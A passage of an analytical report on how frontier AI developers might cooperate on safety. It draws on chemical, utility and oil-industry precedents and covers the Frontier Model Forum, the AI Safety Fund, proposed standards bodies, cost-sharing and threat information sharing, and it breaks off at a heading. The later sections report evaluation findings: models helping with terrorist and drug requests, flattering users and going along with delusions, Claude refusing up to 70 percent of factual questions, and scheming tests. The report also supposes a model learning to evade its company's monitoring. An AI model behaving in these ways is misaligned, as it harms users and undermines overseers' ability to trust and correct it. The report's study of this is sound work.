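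Chief executives had to sign a yearly report on their own company's progress, but until 2002 no outside body had to certify it. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, about a decade after the launch. A member of its board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, since it often limits the penalties rivals can impose on one another.

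Without penalties, a company could sign up and do nothing, and companies with the most to hide might be the most eager to join. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen, because it made careless and careful companies look alike.

They tested the programme with official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and products. Large, well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted more than expected.

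In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. But polluters that found it hard to improve may have been more likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect.

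The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the period. Progress sped up after Responsible Care began, but members improved no faster than before. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the companies that had stayed out, and so put more pressure on them than on its members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this evidence was too weak to be conclusive. King and Lenox had estimated some plants' output from a figure that companies reported inconsistently. For example, a company might report a 20 percent fall in production as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, using direct records of how many people worked at each one.

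The programme seems effective in their raw figures. Air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and 2.6 percent among non-members. But the companies that joined differed from those that didn't, so the researchers looked at conditions at a company's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might persuade the parent company to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

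After this adjustment, members on average reduced pollution no more than comparable non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants polluted 7 to 9 percent more, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another plant in the same company, which may not always be true. Neither study provides good evidence of a benefit, but it is less certain that Responsible Care made pollution worse.

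A disaster had prompted Responsible Care, but both studies measured routine emissions. Disasters are too rare to provide much data, so the programme might have made them less likely without either study detecting it. If an AI safety body made a rare catastrophe slightly less likely, that effect could be just as hard to detect.

### Utilities lend crews after storms

A hurricane can bring down more power lines in one night than a utility's own crews could repair in months, so American electric utilities belong to regional mutual assistance groups. When a utility expects serious damage, it tells its group how many line workers, tree cutters and other specialists it needs. The other members report whom they can spare, and the group matches offers to requests. Members don't have to send anyone, and a company in the storm's path usually keeps its crews at home.

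The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, publishes standard terms for utilities that lend each other crews. The borrower pays the lender's costs, including wages, travel and lodging, from the time the crews leave until they return. The workers remain employees of the lender, but if they injure someone or damage property, the borrower is generally liable, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The lender therefore makes no profit but takes little financial risk. State regulators often let the borrower recover reasonable storm costs from its customers, so customers eventually pay much of the bill.

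Hurricane Sandy tested the system in October 2012, when more than 8 million homes and businesses lost power. The storm was so large that neighbouring utilities needed crews at the same time, and regional groups had to look much further away. Tens of thousands of workers came from other parts of the United States and Canada. The industry later added a national procedure for dividing crews after very large disasters. The number of workers sent shows that companies do help one another, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the power came back because of them.

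In 2016, the electricity industry started a similar programme for cyberattacks. Utilities that join sign a confidentiality agreement and can ask one another for expert help, but again nobody has to provide it. Cyber help is harder to lend than a line crew because a specialist may not know the victim's network and will need access to sensitive systems, and the specialist's own employer may be attacked next.

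Of the four cases, this one transfers least well to AI, because most utilities don't compete for customers. A utility in Ohio won't lose business by helping one in New Jersey recover, whereas an AI developer that repairs a rival's systems may help that rival win back customers. Developers could still copy the utilities' written terms. If they agreed in advance who pays for borrowed engineers and who is liable for their mistakes, lawyers wouldn't have to negotiate those terms during an emergency.

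### Oil companies share equipment

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed from BP's damaged well for 87 days while engineers designed and built much of the equipment needed to contain it.

That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed an initial $1 billion to build a containment system that would be ready before the next spill. They set up the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company to own and run it, and BP and others joined later. The system's most important piece is a capping stack, a large assembly of valves that fits over a damaged well and can shut it. If closing the well would be unsafe, other equipment can carry the oil to ships on the surface.

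A new federal permit rule required companies to show that they could obtain suitable containment equipment before drilling in deep water. They could join the Marine Well Containment Company, pay for access to its system without becoming members, or use a rival provider. But a company couldn't drill there without paying for containment equipment in some way, so the rule largely solved the free-rider problem without requiring the oil companies to punish one another.

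In a government-supervised exercise in 2012, crews lowered a capping stack to the seabed and tested it. The exercise is good evidence that crews can deliver and install the equipment, but it couldn't reproduce the pressure, damage and confusion of a real blowout. The system also does nothing to prevent blowouts. An article in Claims Journal described INPO's inspections as a possible model for the oil industry, but the Marine Well Containment Company doesn't inspect its members' drilling.

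### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The four industries differ in whether they can punish members, whether a regulator backs them, whether members compete for customers, and whether outsiders can tell careful members from careless ones.

| Scheme | Sanctions | Regulator in the background | Members compete for customers | Outsiders can tell members apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong: peer pressure, insurance costs and suspension | Yes, and it can close plants | Only in some areas | The insurer can, the public mostly can't |
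| Responsible Care before 2002 | Almost none in practice | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes | Yes | Poorly |
| Utility mutual assistance | Mostly loss of goodwill | Yes, at state level | Mostly not | Yes, customers can see who restores power |
| Marine Well Containment Company | No drilling permit without access to equipment | Yes | Yes, though they sell similar oil | Yes, on access to equipment |
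| Frontier AI | Weak | Partly | Yes, intensely | Partly |

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company but don't compete with it. They note that rivals may use penalties for their own advantage. Frontier developers face few penalties from such outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't give members safety scores that could raise their insurance costs. A developer that ignored a common standard might lose other companies' goodwill or find it harder to defend a lawsuit. Because so little insurance is available, an insurer can't put as much pressure on OpenAI as NEIL can on a nuclear operator.

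Developers have some reason to fear the government, since a serious accident could lead to stricter laws than California's reporting rule. Trout argues that the threat of regulation, peer pressure and dependence on fragile public trust all helped nuclear self-regulation succeed, and that frontier AI could make more use of them. But no American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors. An AI safety body that caught a member ignoring its warnings could tell the public or a state official, but it couldn't count on anyone to shut the model down.

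Frontier AI differs most clearly from nuclear power in how strongly its companies compete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a race for market share that AI companies may see as a matter of survival, and argues that this race skews their research spending. In nuclear power, stronger competition is now testing cooperation through INPO. Several companies are developing new kinds of reactor, and Place told Gallier that they understandably want to protect their designs. INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of them just so that they can talk. Established operators also compete in some places, but they still share safety information and keep power-market data to themselves.

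The oil companies show that competitors can share a great deal if it doesn't reveal how they make money. Shell learns very little about where Chevron expects to find oil by sharing a capping stack with it. AI developers may find it easier to share an emergency team or a secure testing centre than to let rivals inspect their training methods. There are also few of them, which should help. INPO has 22 members, while the chemical association had about 180 when King and Lenox studied it.

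When the public can't tell companies apart, it may blame every developer for one company's accident, which gives them all a reason to cooperate. But if nobody can see which developer is careless, that developer can join a safety programme, benefit from its reputation and do very little. The chemical industry had problems with both shared blame and this kind of free-riding. INPO avoided free-riding without publishing its scores, because the insurer and the other chief executives could see who was doing badly.

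Frontier AI partly meets this condition because outsiders can test a model once it is public. They can learn much less about how well a developer protects its models from theft or how it uses new ones internally before release. A frontier safety body would need to inspect these practices itself and report the results to someone who could act on them.

The permit rule that supported the Marine Well Containment Company might be easier to copy than INPO's inspections. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to show that it had access to a trained response team and enough spare computing power to deal with an incident. It could build these itself or pay for a shared service. But oil companies need a permit to drill, whereas American AI developers generally don't need one to release a model. Until they do, a large customer or insurer could write the same requirement into its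 contracts, though a developer could avoid it by doing business with someone else.

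## What safety work do AI developers pay for together?

Six frontier developers run the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation, and four of them have paid into a joint research fund. Neither the Forum nor the fund has much money. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a more ambitious body to set safety standards, but they don't appear to have published a budget or said how they would divide the cost.

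### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and it does no lobbying. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under a board of members' representatives. In late 2025 the board had one representative from each of the six companies and nobody from outside the industry.

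A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, and its safety reviews must be able to delay a release. It must also promise financial support for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. If members keep that promise, none of them can save money by leaving as soon as the others have paid.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum doesn't appear to publish each member's fee or the size of its staff. If the six companies split the 2025 total equally, each paid $500,000. INPO, the nuclear operators' safety body, has an annual budget about 37 times the Forum's 2025 revenue. Between 55 and 61 percent of the Forum's spending in those two years went to programmes, and most of the rest went to administration.

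These figures understate what the members contribute, because their own employees do some of the work. For example, experts from inside and outside the companies met regularly to discuss biological risks, and their discussions informed three papers. One is about when a model knows enough biology to need further assessment or stronger safeguards. Other papers cover computer security, safety testing and the use of outside assessors.

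In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was seeking comments on a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that an assessor scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easily someone else could discover it. The combined rating should help developers fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. It should also let OpenAI and Google compare their findings, which is hard if one calls a jailbreak serious and the other calls it minor.

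The Forum doesn't yet know whether different assessors will give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it plans to test this. Executives from five members praised the method in the announcement. Nobody from Meta did, though that doesn't show that Meta opposed it.

Work like this costs little, and every developer can use the result. But a developer can ignore it, because the Forum doesn't inspect its members as INPO does.

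### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund to pay for research outside the companies. The philanthropic backers were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitment at over $10 million. It described the contributions as funding and didn't mention computing credits or say how much each donor gave.

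The Frontier Model Forum later gave the fund's size as $12 million. The fund granted $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, about $9.2 million in total. That leaves at most $2.8 million before running costs. The Forum also says it has allocated "more than $10m", but does not explain why this is higher than the total for the two rounds.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund asked for second-round proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100, but didn't award the money until November 2025. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit that had run the fund from the start, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over the fund itself. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

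Some of the grants paid for tests that every developer can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used grant money from four developers and a few philanthropists to make the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with photographs and microscope images. A developer can use it to check whether a model gives laboratory advice that might help someone make a dangerous virus. SecureBio has made the questions available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

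Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model could help with a bacterial attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that the work was complete, but six months later Nemesys Insights still had not released the prompts, pending a review of whether they were dangerous. Some safety tests are therefore hard to share with everyone, even if sharing them is free.

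Amazon and Meta aren't on the fund's list of supporters, but they can use the virology test as easily as the companies that paid for it. This is a mild form of free riding, because both companies pay fees to the Forum, which now runs the fund, and neither was a member when the fund began.

The fund is tiny beside the developers' income. Sam Altman expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to reach just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. At that rate, OpenAI entered 2026 taking in about $2.3 million an hour:

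$20 billion ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ $2.3 million

$12 million ÷ $2.3 million ≈ 5 hours

At that rate, the whole fund equals 0.06 percent of OpenAI's revenue for one year, or a little over five hours' worth. The fund has had to last for more than two years, and the philanthropists paid part of it.

Developers have put very little money into their joint fund. The theory of public goods would predict this, but it isn't proof of free riding. Developers also pay for safety research on their own models, which they may prefer because the results can improve their products. Useful work also doesn't always require a large budget, since 322 good questions can be useful to the whole industry.

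### Computing credits and donated software

Developers also contribute to joint work that they don't run. The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, pays researchers to find ways of keeping advanced AI under human control. It began with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million in cash in early 2026. Anthropic is also a backer, but the amount it contributed doesn't appear to have been published.

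Credits aren't worth the same as cash, because a researcher can spend them only on Amazon's machines. They may also cost Amazon much less than face value if those machines would otherwise stand idle. But an academic who needs to run a large experiment might find them more useful than a modest grant. The British institute leads the selection of projects, so OpenAI can't simply choose research that suits it.

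In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. All three donated software, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pay dues that help cover the foundation's running costs.

The foundation's main purpose is to make products work together, which may explain why it was easier to set up than a large safety fund. If Anthropic's models can use more tools, Anthropic can sell more of its product straight away, while a virology test brings in no customers.

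### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American body that would test the strongest AI models before release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it.

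Hassabis thought most of the money would probably come from industry. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as writing that the funding "would need to be substantial" to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in the Chinese report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

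On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body like the one Hassabis proposed, but the details of SAFA come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Other outlets mostly repeated that story, so their articles add little evidence, and Stan noted that her own outlet hadn't verified it. As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan until one does.

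According to these reports, SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and turn the companies' voluntary safety promises into practical requirements. A promise to test a model "thoroughly", for instance, would need a list of tests and a passing score before an auditor could check it.

The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, which it recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some members doubt that the centre has the resources for increasingly complicated tests, and want SAFA to run its own tests as well. Others may worry about duplication, because nobody has decided how the two would divide the work.

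SAFA would cost far more if it ran tests than if it only wrote standards. The government centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That puts the British budget at about $80 million. If SAFA needed as much and its three founders split the cost equally, each would pay about $27 million a year, more than twice the entire AI Safety Fund.

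SAFA's membership and enforcement powers are also unclear. 李 reports that the first assessments are not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models (models that anyone can download), although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta could then benefit from any public trust SAFA creates without paying for it. But outsiders may have good reasons to avoid rules their largest rivals wrote, and the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

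The companies already have the Forum, so it isn't obvious why they need another organisation. One reason may be that Meta sits on the Forum's board, and a new body would let the other three go ahead without it. Another may be that SAFA would be more closely involved in testing. But someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create a new body mainly to answer public concern. A published budget and real penalties would be better evidence that SAFA has a greater purpose than a well-known chief executive would be.

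### Ways to divide the bill

Any large joint programme needs a rule for who pays what. Suppose five developers have to raise $100 million a year. They could pay equal dues, or split the cost in proportion to their AI revenue, the computing power they use, or the expected accident losses each one causes. The amounts below are invented to show how much the choice could matter.

| Developer | Equal dues | By AI revenue | By computing power | By risk |
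|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the market leader | $20 million | $40 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| B, its closest rival | $20 million | $30 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| C, a cautious company | $20 million | $15 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| D, which gives its models away | $20 million | $10 million | $25 million | $20 million |
| E, a small company with poor security | $20 million | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |

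If the programme saved each developer $60 million, as in the earlier example, all five would gain under any of these rules. They could still argue for months, because basing payments on risk instead of revenue would save A $25 million a year and make E pay $25 million more.

Equal dues are simple and don't require any company to reveal its figures, but they are hardest on small companies. If E expected to save only $15 million from the programme, it would refuse to pay $20 million, and the others might lose the member whose security most needs to improve.

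Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford, and FINRA bases part of its fees on it. An auditor could fairly easily check the revenue of a company that sells only AI, but would find it much harder to decide how much of Google's advertising revenue comes from AI. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal use would also pay very little, even though that model might be the most dangerous one in the industry.

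Computing power is more closely related than revenue to what a company is building. D would pay $25 million if shares were based on computing power and $10 million if they were based on revenue, because it trains large models and gives them away. However, companies may not want rivals to know how much computing power they use, so an independent accountant would have to collect the figures. The rule should also exclude computing power used for safety tests, or developers would pay more for running them. As training methods improve, an equally dangerous model may need less computing power, and its developer would then pay less.

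Charging by risk looks fairest, and it gives E a reason to improve its security if doing so lowers its bill. But nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe well enough to tell whether E's share should be 15 percent or 30 percent. Members might also hide problems from an assessor whose findings could raise their fees. And if E can leave, it might do so rather than pay a $30 million bill.

Nuclear operators avoid part of this difficulty because their INPO dues depend mainly on size, and only their insurance prices depend on safety. AI developers could copy this, but for now they can't buy enough insurance for its price to have much influence.

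### A pooled fund for independent assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a way to divide costs and protect outside assessors. Each leading AI company could pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. A company that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. Five companies within that range would raise between $50 million and $250 million, and the total would grow automatically with the industry.

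The formula can undercharge developers that rent their computing power, because the company that built the data centre records the capital spending. OpenAI's commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years average $175 billion a year, and 0.05 percent of that is $87.5 million. But OpenAI might owe only a fraction of this unless the fund also counted rent.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund, not the companies, choose and pay the assessors. They compare it to the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. The owners still paid for their own inspections, but no single owner employed the inspector. Similar associations later inspected cars and medical devices.

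Koivula and Tlaie argue for a pool because assessors may be lenient with companies that pay them directly. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. An AI assessor has a similar reason to be lenient if it gets most of its income from one developer, owns shares in that developer or hopes to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Tlaie works at SaferAI, which develops methods of assessing AI risk, so organisations like his could benefit from the plan.

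A pool prevents one company from dismissing an assessor that criticises it, but the assessor still depends on the industry. If assessments delayed everyone's releases, all the contributors might want to pay less or face gentler assessments. They could threaten to stop paying, or appoint managers who would pick more agreeable assessors. A fixed formula and contributions promised several years in advance would make this harder, and a law requiring the payments would make it harder still.

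An independent administrator would also help. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund under the Meridian Institute as a precedent, but that precedent weakened when Meridian closed and control of the fund passed to the Forum, whose board consists entirely of company representatives.

The White House is taking a different approach. Companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the administration, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December 2026 that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same conflict of interest that a pool should reduce. It could still do honest work, particularly if it values its reputation more than any one client, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had.

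Independent funding also doesn't guarantee that evaluators get enough access. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors, and researchers complained that the programme was much narrower than he had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

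One of the four, Apollo Research, had already received a grant from the AI Safety Fund. It explained that if an employee whom OpenAI hadn't approved in advance contacted its assessors, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. That might deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. A common standard could settle some of these disputes before an assessor arrives by listing the systems and staff that each developer must make available and requiring the assessor to publish any refusal. Without such a standard, a company could pay its full share into an independent fund and still prevent assessors from speaking to the employees who knew what had gone wrong.

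## What do developers tell one another about threats and flaws?

A developer often discovers a flaw in its models, or an attack that uses them, before anyone else. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a largely automated cyberattack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. If the attackers could have done the same with a rival's model, a quick warning might have protected the rival too. Since March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement that lets them exchange such warnings. They have published very little about how often they do so.

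### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could tell one another. It also tried sharing information on a small scale. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

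The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could make a model unsafe, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from).
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it, including details of who is attacking and how.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

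The scope is deliberately limited to serious risks to national security and public safety, so it probably doesn't cover the harms to users' mental health that people are suing OpenAI over.

Sharing is voluntary. The Forum doesn't appear to have published the agreement, but its descriptions of it don't mention any duty to send a warning. If Google found a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, it could choose when to tell Anthropic, or not tell it at all.

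Confidentiality depends partly on who receives the information and partly on how they may use it. The channel is private and open only to members. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of the information, including testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and training a model to fix a known safety gap. Anthropic could therefore use a jailbreak shared by OpenAI to train Claude to resist it, but not to make Claude better at writing advertisements.

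Safety information is harder to separate from commercially useful information when it concerns dangerous capabilities. A report on how a model became good at finding software flaws would help a rival prepare its defences, but might also help it build a better coding product. If OpenAI gave Google such a report, it would struggle to tell how Google had used it.

### What the members say they have shared

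In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions on "dual-use" prompts, requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to safety improvements at member companies.

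Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, confirmed to a congressional subcommittee in June that all six members were party to the agreement, and he called the channel a success (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He gave no figures or examples of what had passed through it, and he was describing his own organisation's work.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings the members have sent, who sent them or how quickly. One company might have supplied 200 jailbreaks while the other five only read them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear in November 2025, and later updates supplied only a few of them. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum promised to publish more lessons over the coming months, but its *Publications* page listed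 none as of September.

Some of this secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak is useful to attackers. Aggregate figures are much less dangerous, so the Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category, how many members contributed, the typical delay before a warning went out, and the share of reported flaws that recipients fixed. It could also show the full record to someone outside the Forum, as INPO does when it shares its plant evaluations with the nuclear industry's insurer.

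Developers outside the Forum, such as Elon Musk's xAI, have no automatic right to these warnings. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with other frontier companies, but in May it still described this as future work. Until that sharing begins, an attacker who loses access to six companies' models can try those of a seventh company that may not know about the attack.

### Cooperation against copying

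In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often legitimately distill their own models. Distillation is adversarial when a competitor does it on a large scale, in violation of the teacher model's terms of service.

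Someone trying to copy AI models might spread millions of questions over thousands of accounts at several developers, so that no account looks unusual. If OpenAI recognised the pattern, it could tell Google which IP addresses and types of question to look for, and Google could search its own records. Each company would catch accounts it might have missed alone.

The companies have a commercial reason to do this, since they lose customers who switch to rival models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), by a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, notes that many of the Chinese models allegedly trained this way are cheaper than the originals or free.

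Meserole also presents copying as a safety problem. The student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards, and if its maker releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities for an attack. He told Congress that efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail unless something was also done about distillation. This is a strong claim that suits his members' commercial interests, but the basic argument is sound, because a developer can't withdraw a dangerous capability from a copy on somebody else's computers.

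The distillation work suggests that developers might share most readily when their own revenue is at risk, since three rivals cooperated against companies that were taking their customers. But the risk to revenue evidently wasn't enough on its own to overcome legal concerns. In early 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying, more than a year before Bloomberg's report. FDD attributes some of the companies' caution to competition law, because evidence of copying can include user data or information that affects prices.

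Members also shared jailbreaks, which threaten safety more directly than they threaten sales. People outside the Forum don't have figures for each category, so they can't tell which one members share more freely.

Another explanation is that developers find it easiest to share when an outsider is to blame. Reporting someone who copies its models doesn't embarrass OpenAI or give a plaintiff evidence against it. OpenAI would find it harder to tell Google that an unreleased OpenAI model had learned to evade the company's monitoring. The agreement would allow such a warning, but the Forum hasn't named a case in which a member sent one.

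### Testing each other's models

A company can warn others about its own flaws only if it knows about them and is willing to disclose them. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took a more direct approach by testing each other's models. They published their results together in August.

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the connection that software developers pay to use. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. The tests covered only models that were already public: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. Anthropic couldn't run tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, but OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning at length.

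Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half of the exercise. They had a version of Claude hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, playing users who wanted flattery, help with a crime or an AI that would act without its operators' knowledge. Another Claude model scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making illegal drugs, when given instructions that encouraged this. A simple request was usually enough. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and some went along with users who seemed to be losing touch with reality.

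OpenAI (2025) tested Claude's obedience to instructions, resistance to jailbreaks, accuracy and tendency to scheme. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on the scheming tests.

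Both companies warned against treating these results as a precise ranking. Anthropic had built its tests for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the unfamiliar tools in about 6 percent of conversations. A company could also choose tests that make a rival look bad. Bowman and colleagues rated o3 at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, which is some evidence that this didn't happen. But the two companies showed each other their results before publication, which might have softened the wording.

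The exercise gave OpenAI some new scenarios to test, such as whether a model would report its operator to the press, but much of what Anthropic found matched problems OpenAI was already working on. The results also came too late to affect a release, because the models had been on sale for some time and OpenAI had already launched their successor, GPT-5.

Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. These exercises take a lot of organising, and each company has to learn how to use the other's models properly. Publishing the tests can help more people with less effort, because any developer can run them before releasing a model, without a rival's help.

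OpenAI and Anthropic have considered testing each other's models again. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement before that summer's security incidents. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, says the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding deal earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

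Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), published on an investment site, said the deal had failed at the contract stage. All three articles seem to draw on The Information's reporting, so they aren't independent evidence. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a deal or a second round of tests.

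Even a completed deal on those terms would have left out the models that most need testing. A rival that tested OpenAI's next model would learn what the model could do months before customers did. Outside evaluators don't have this conflict of interest, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies are expanding their work with such evaluators, although there are doubts about the methods. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

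### Why a developer might keep quiet

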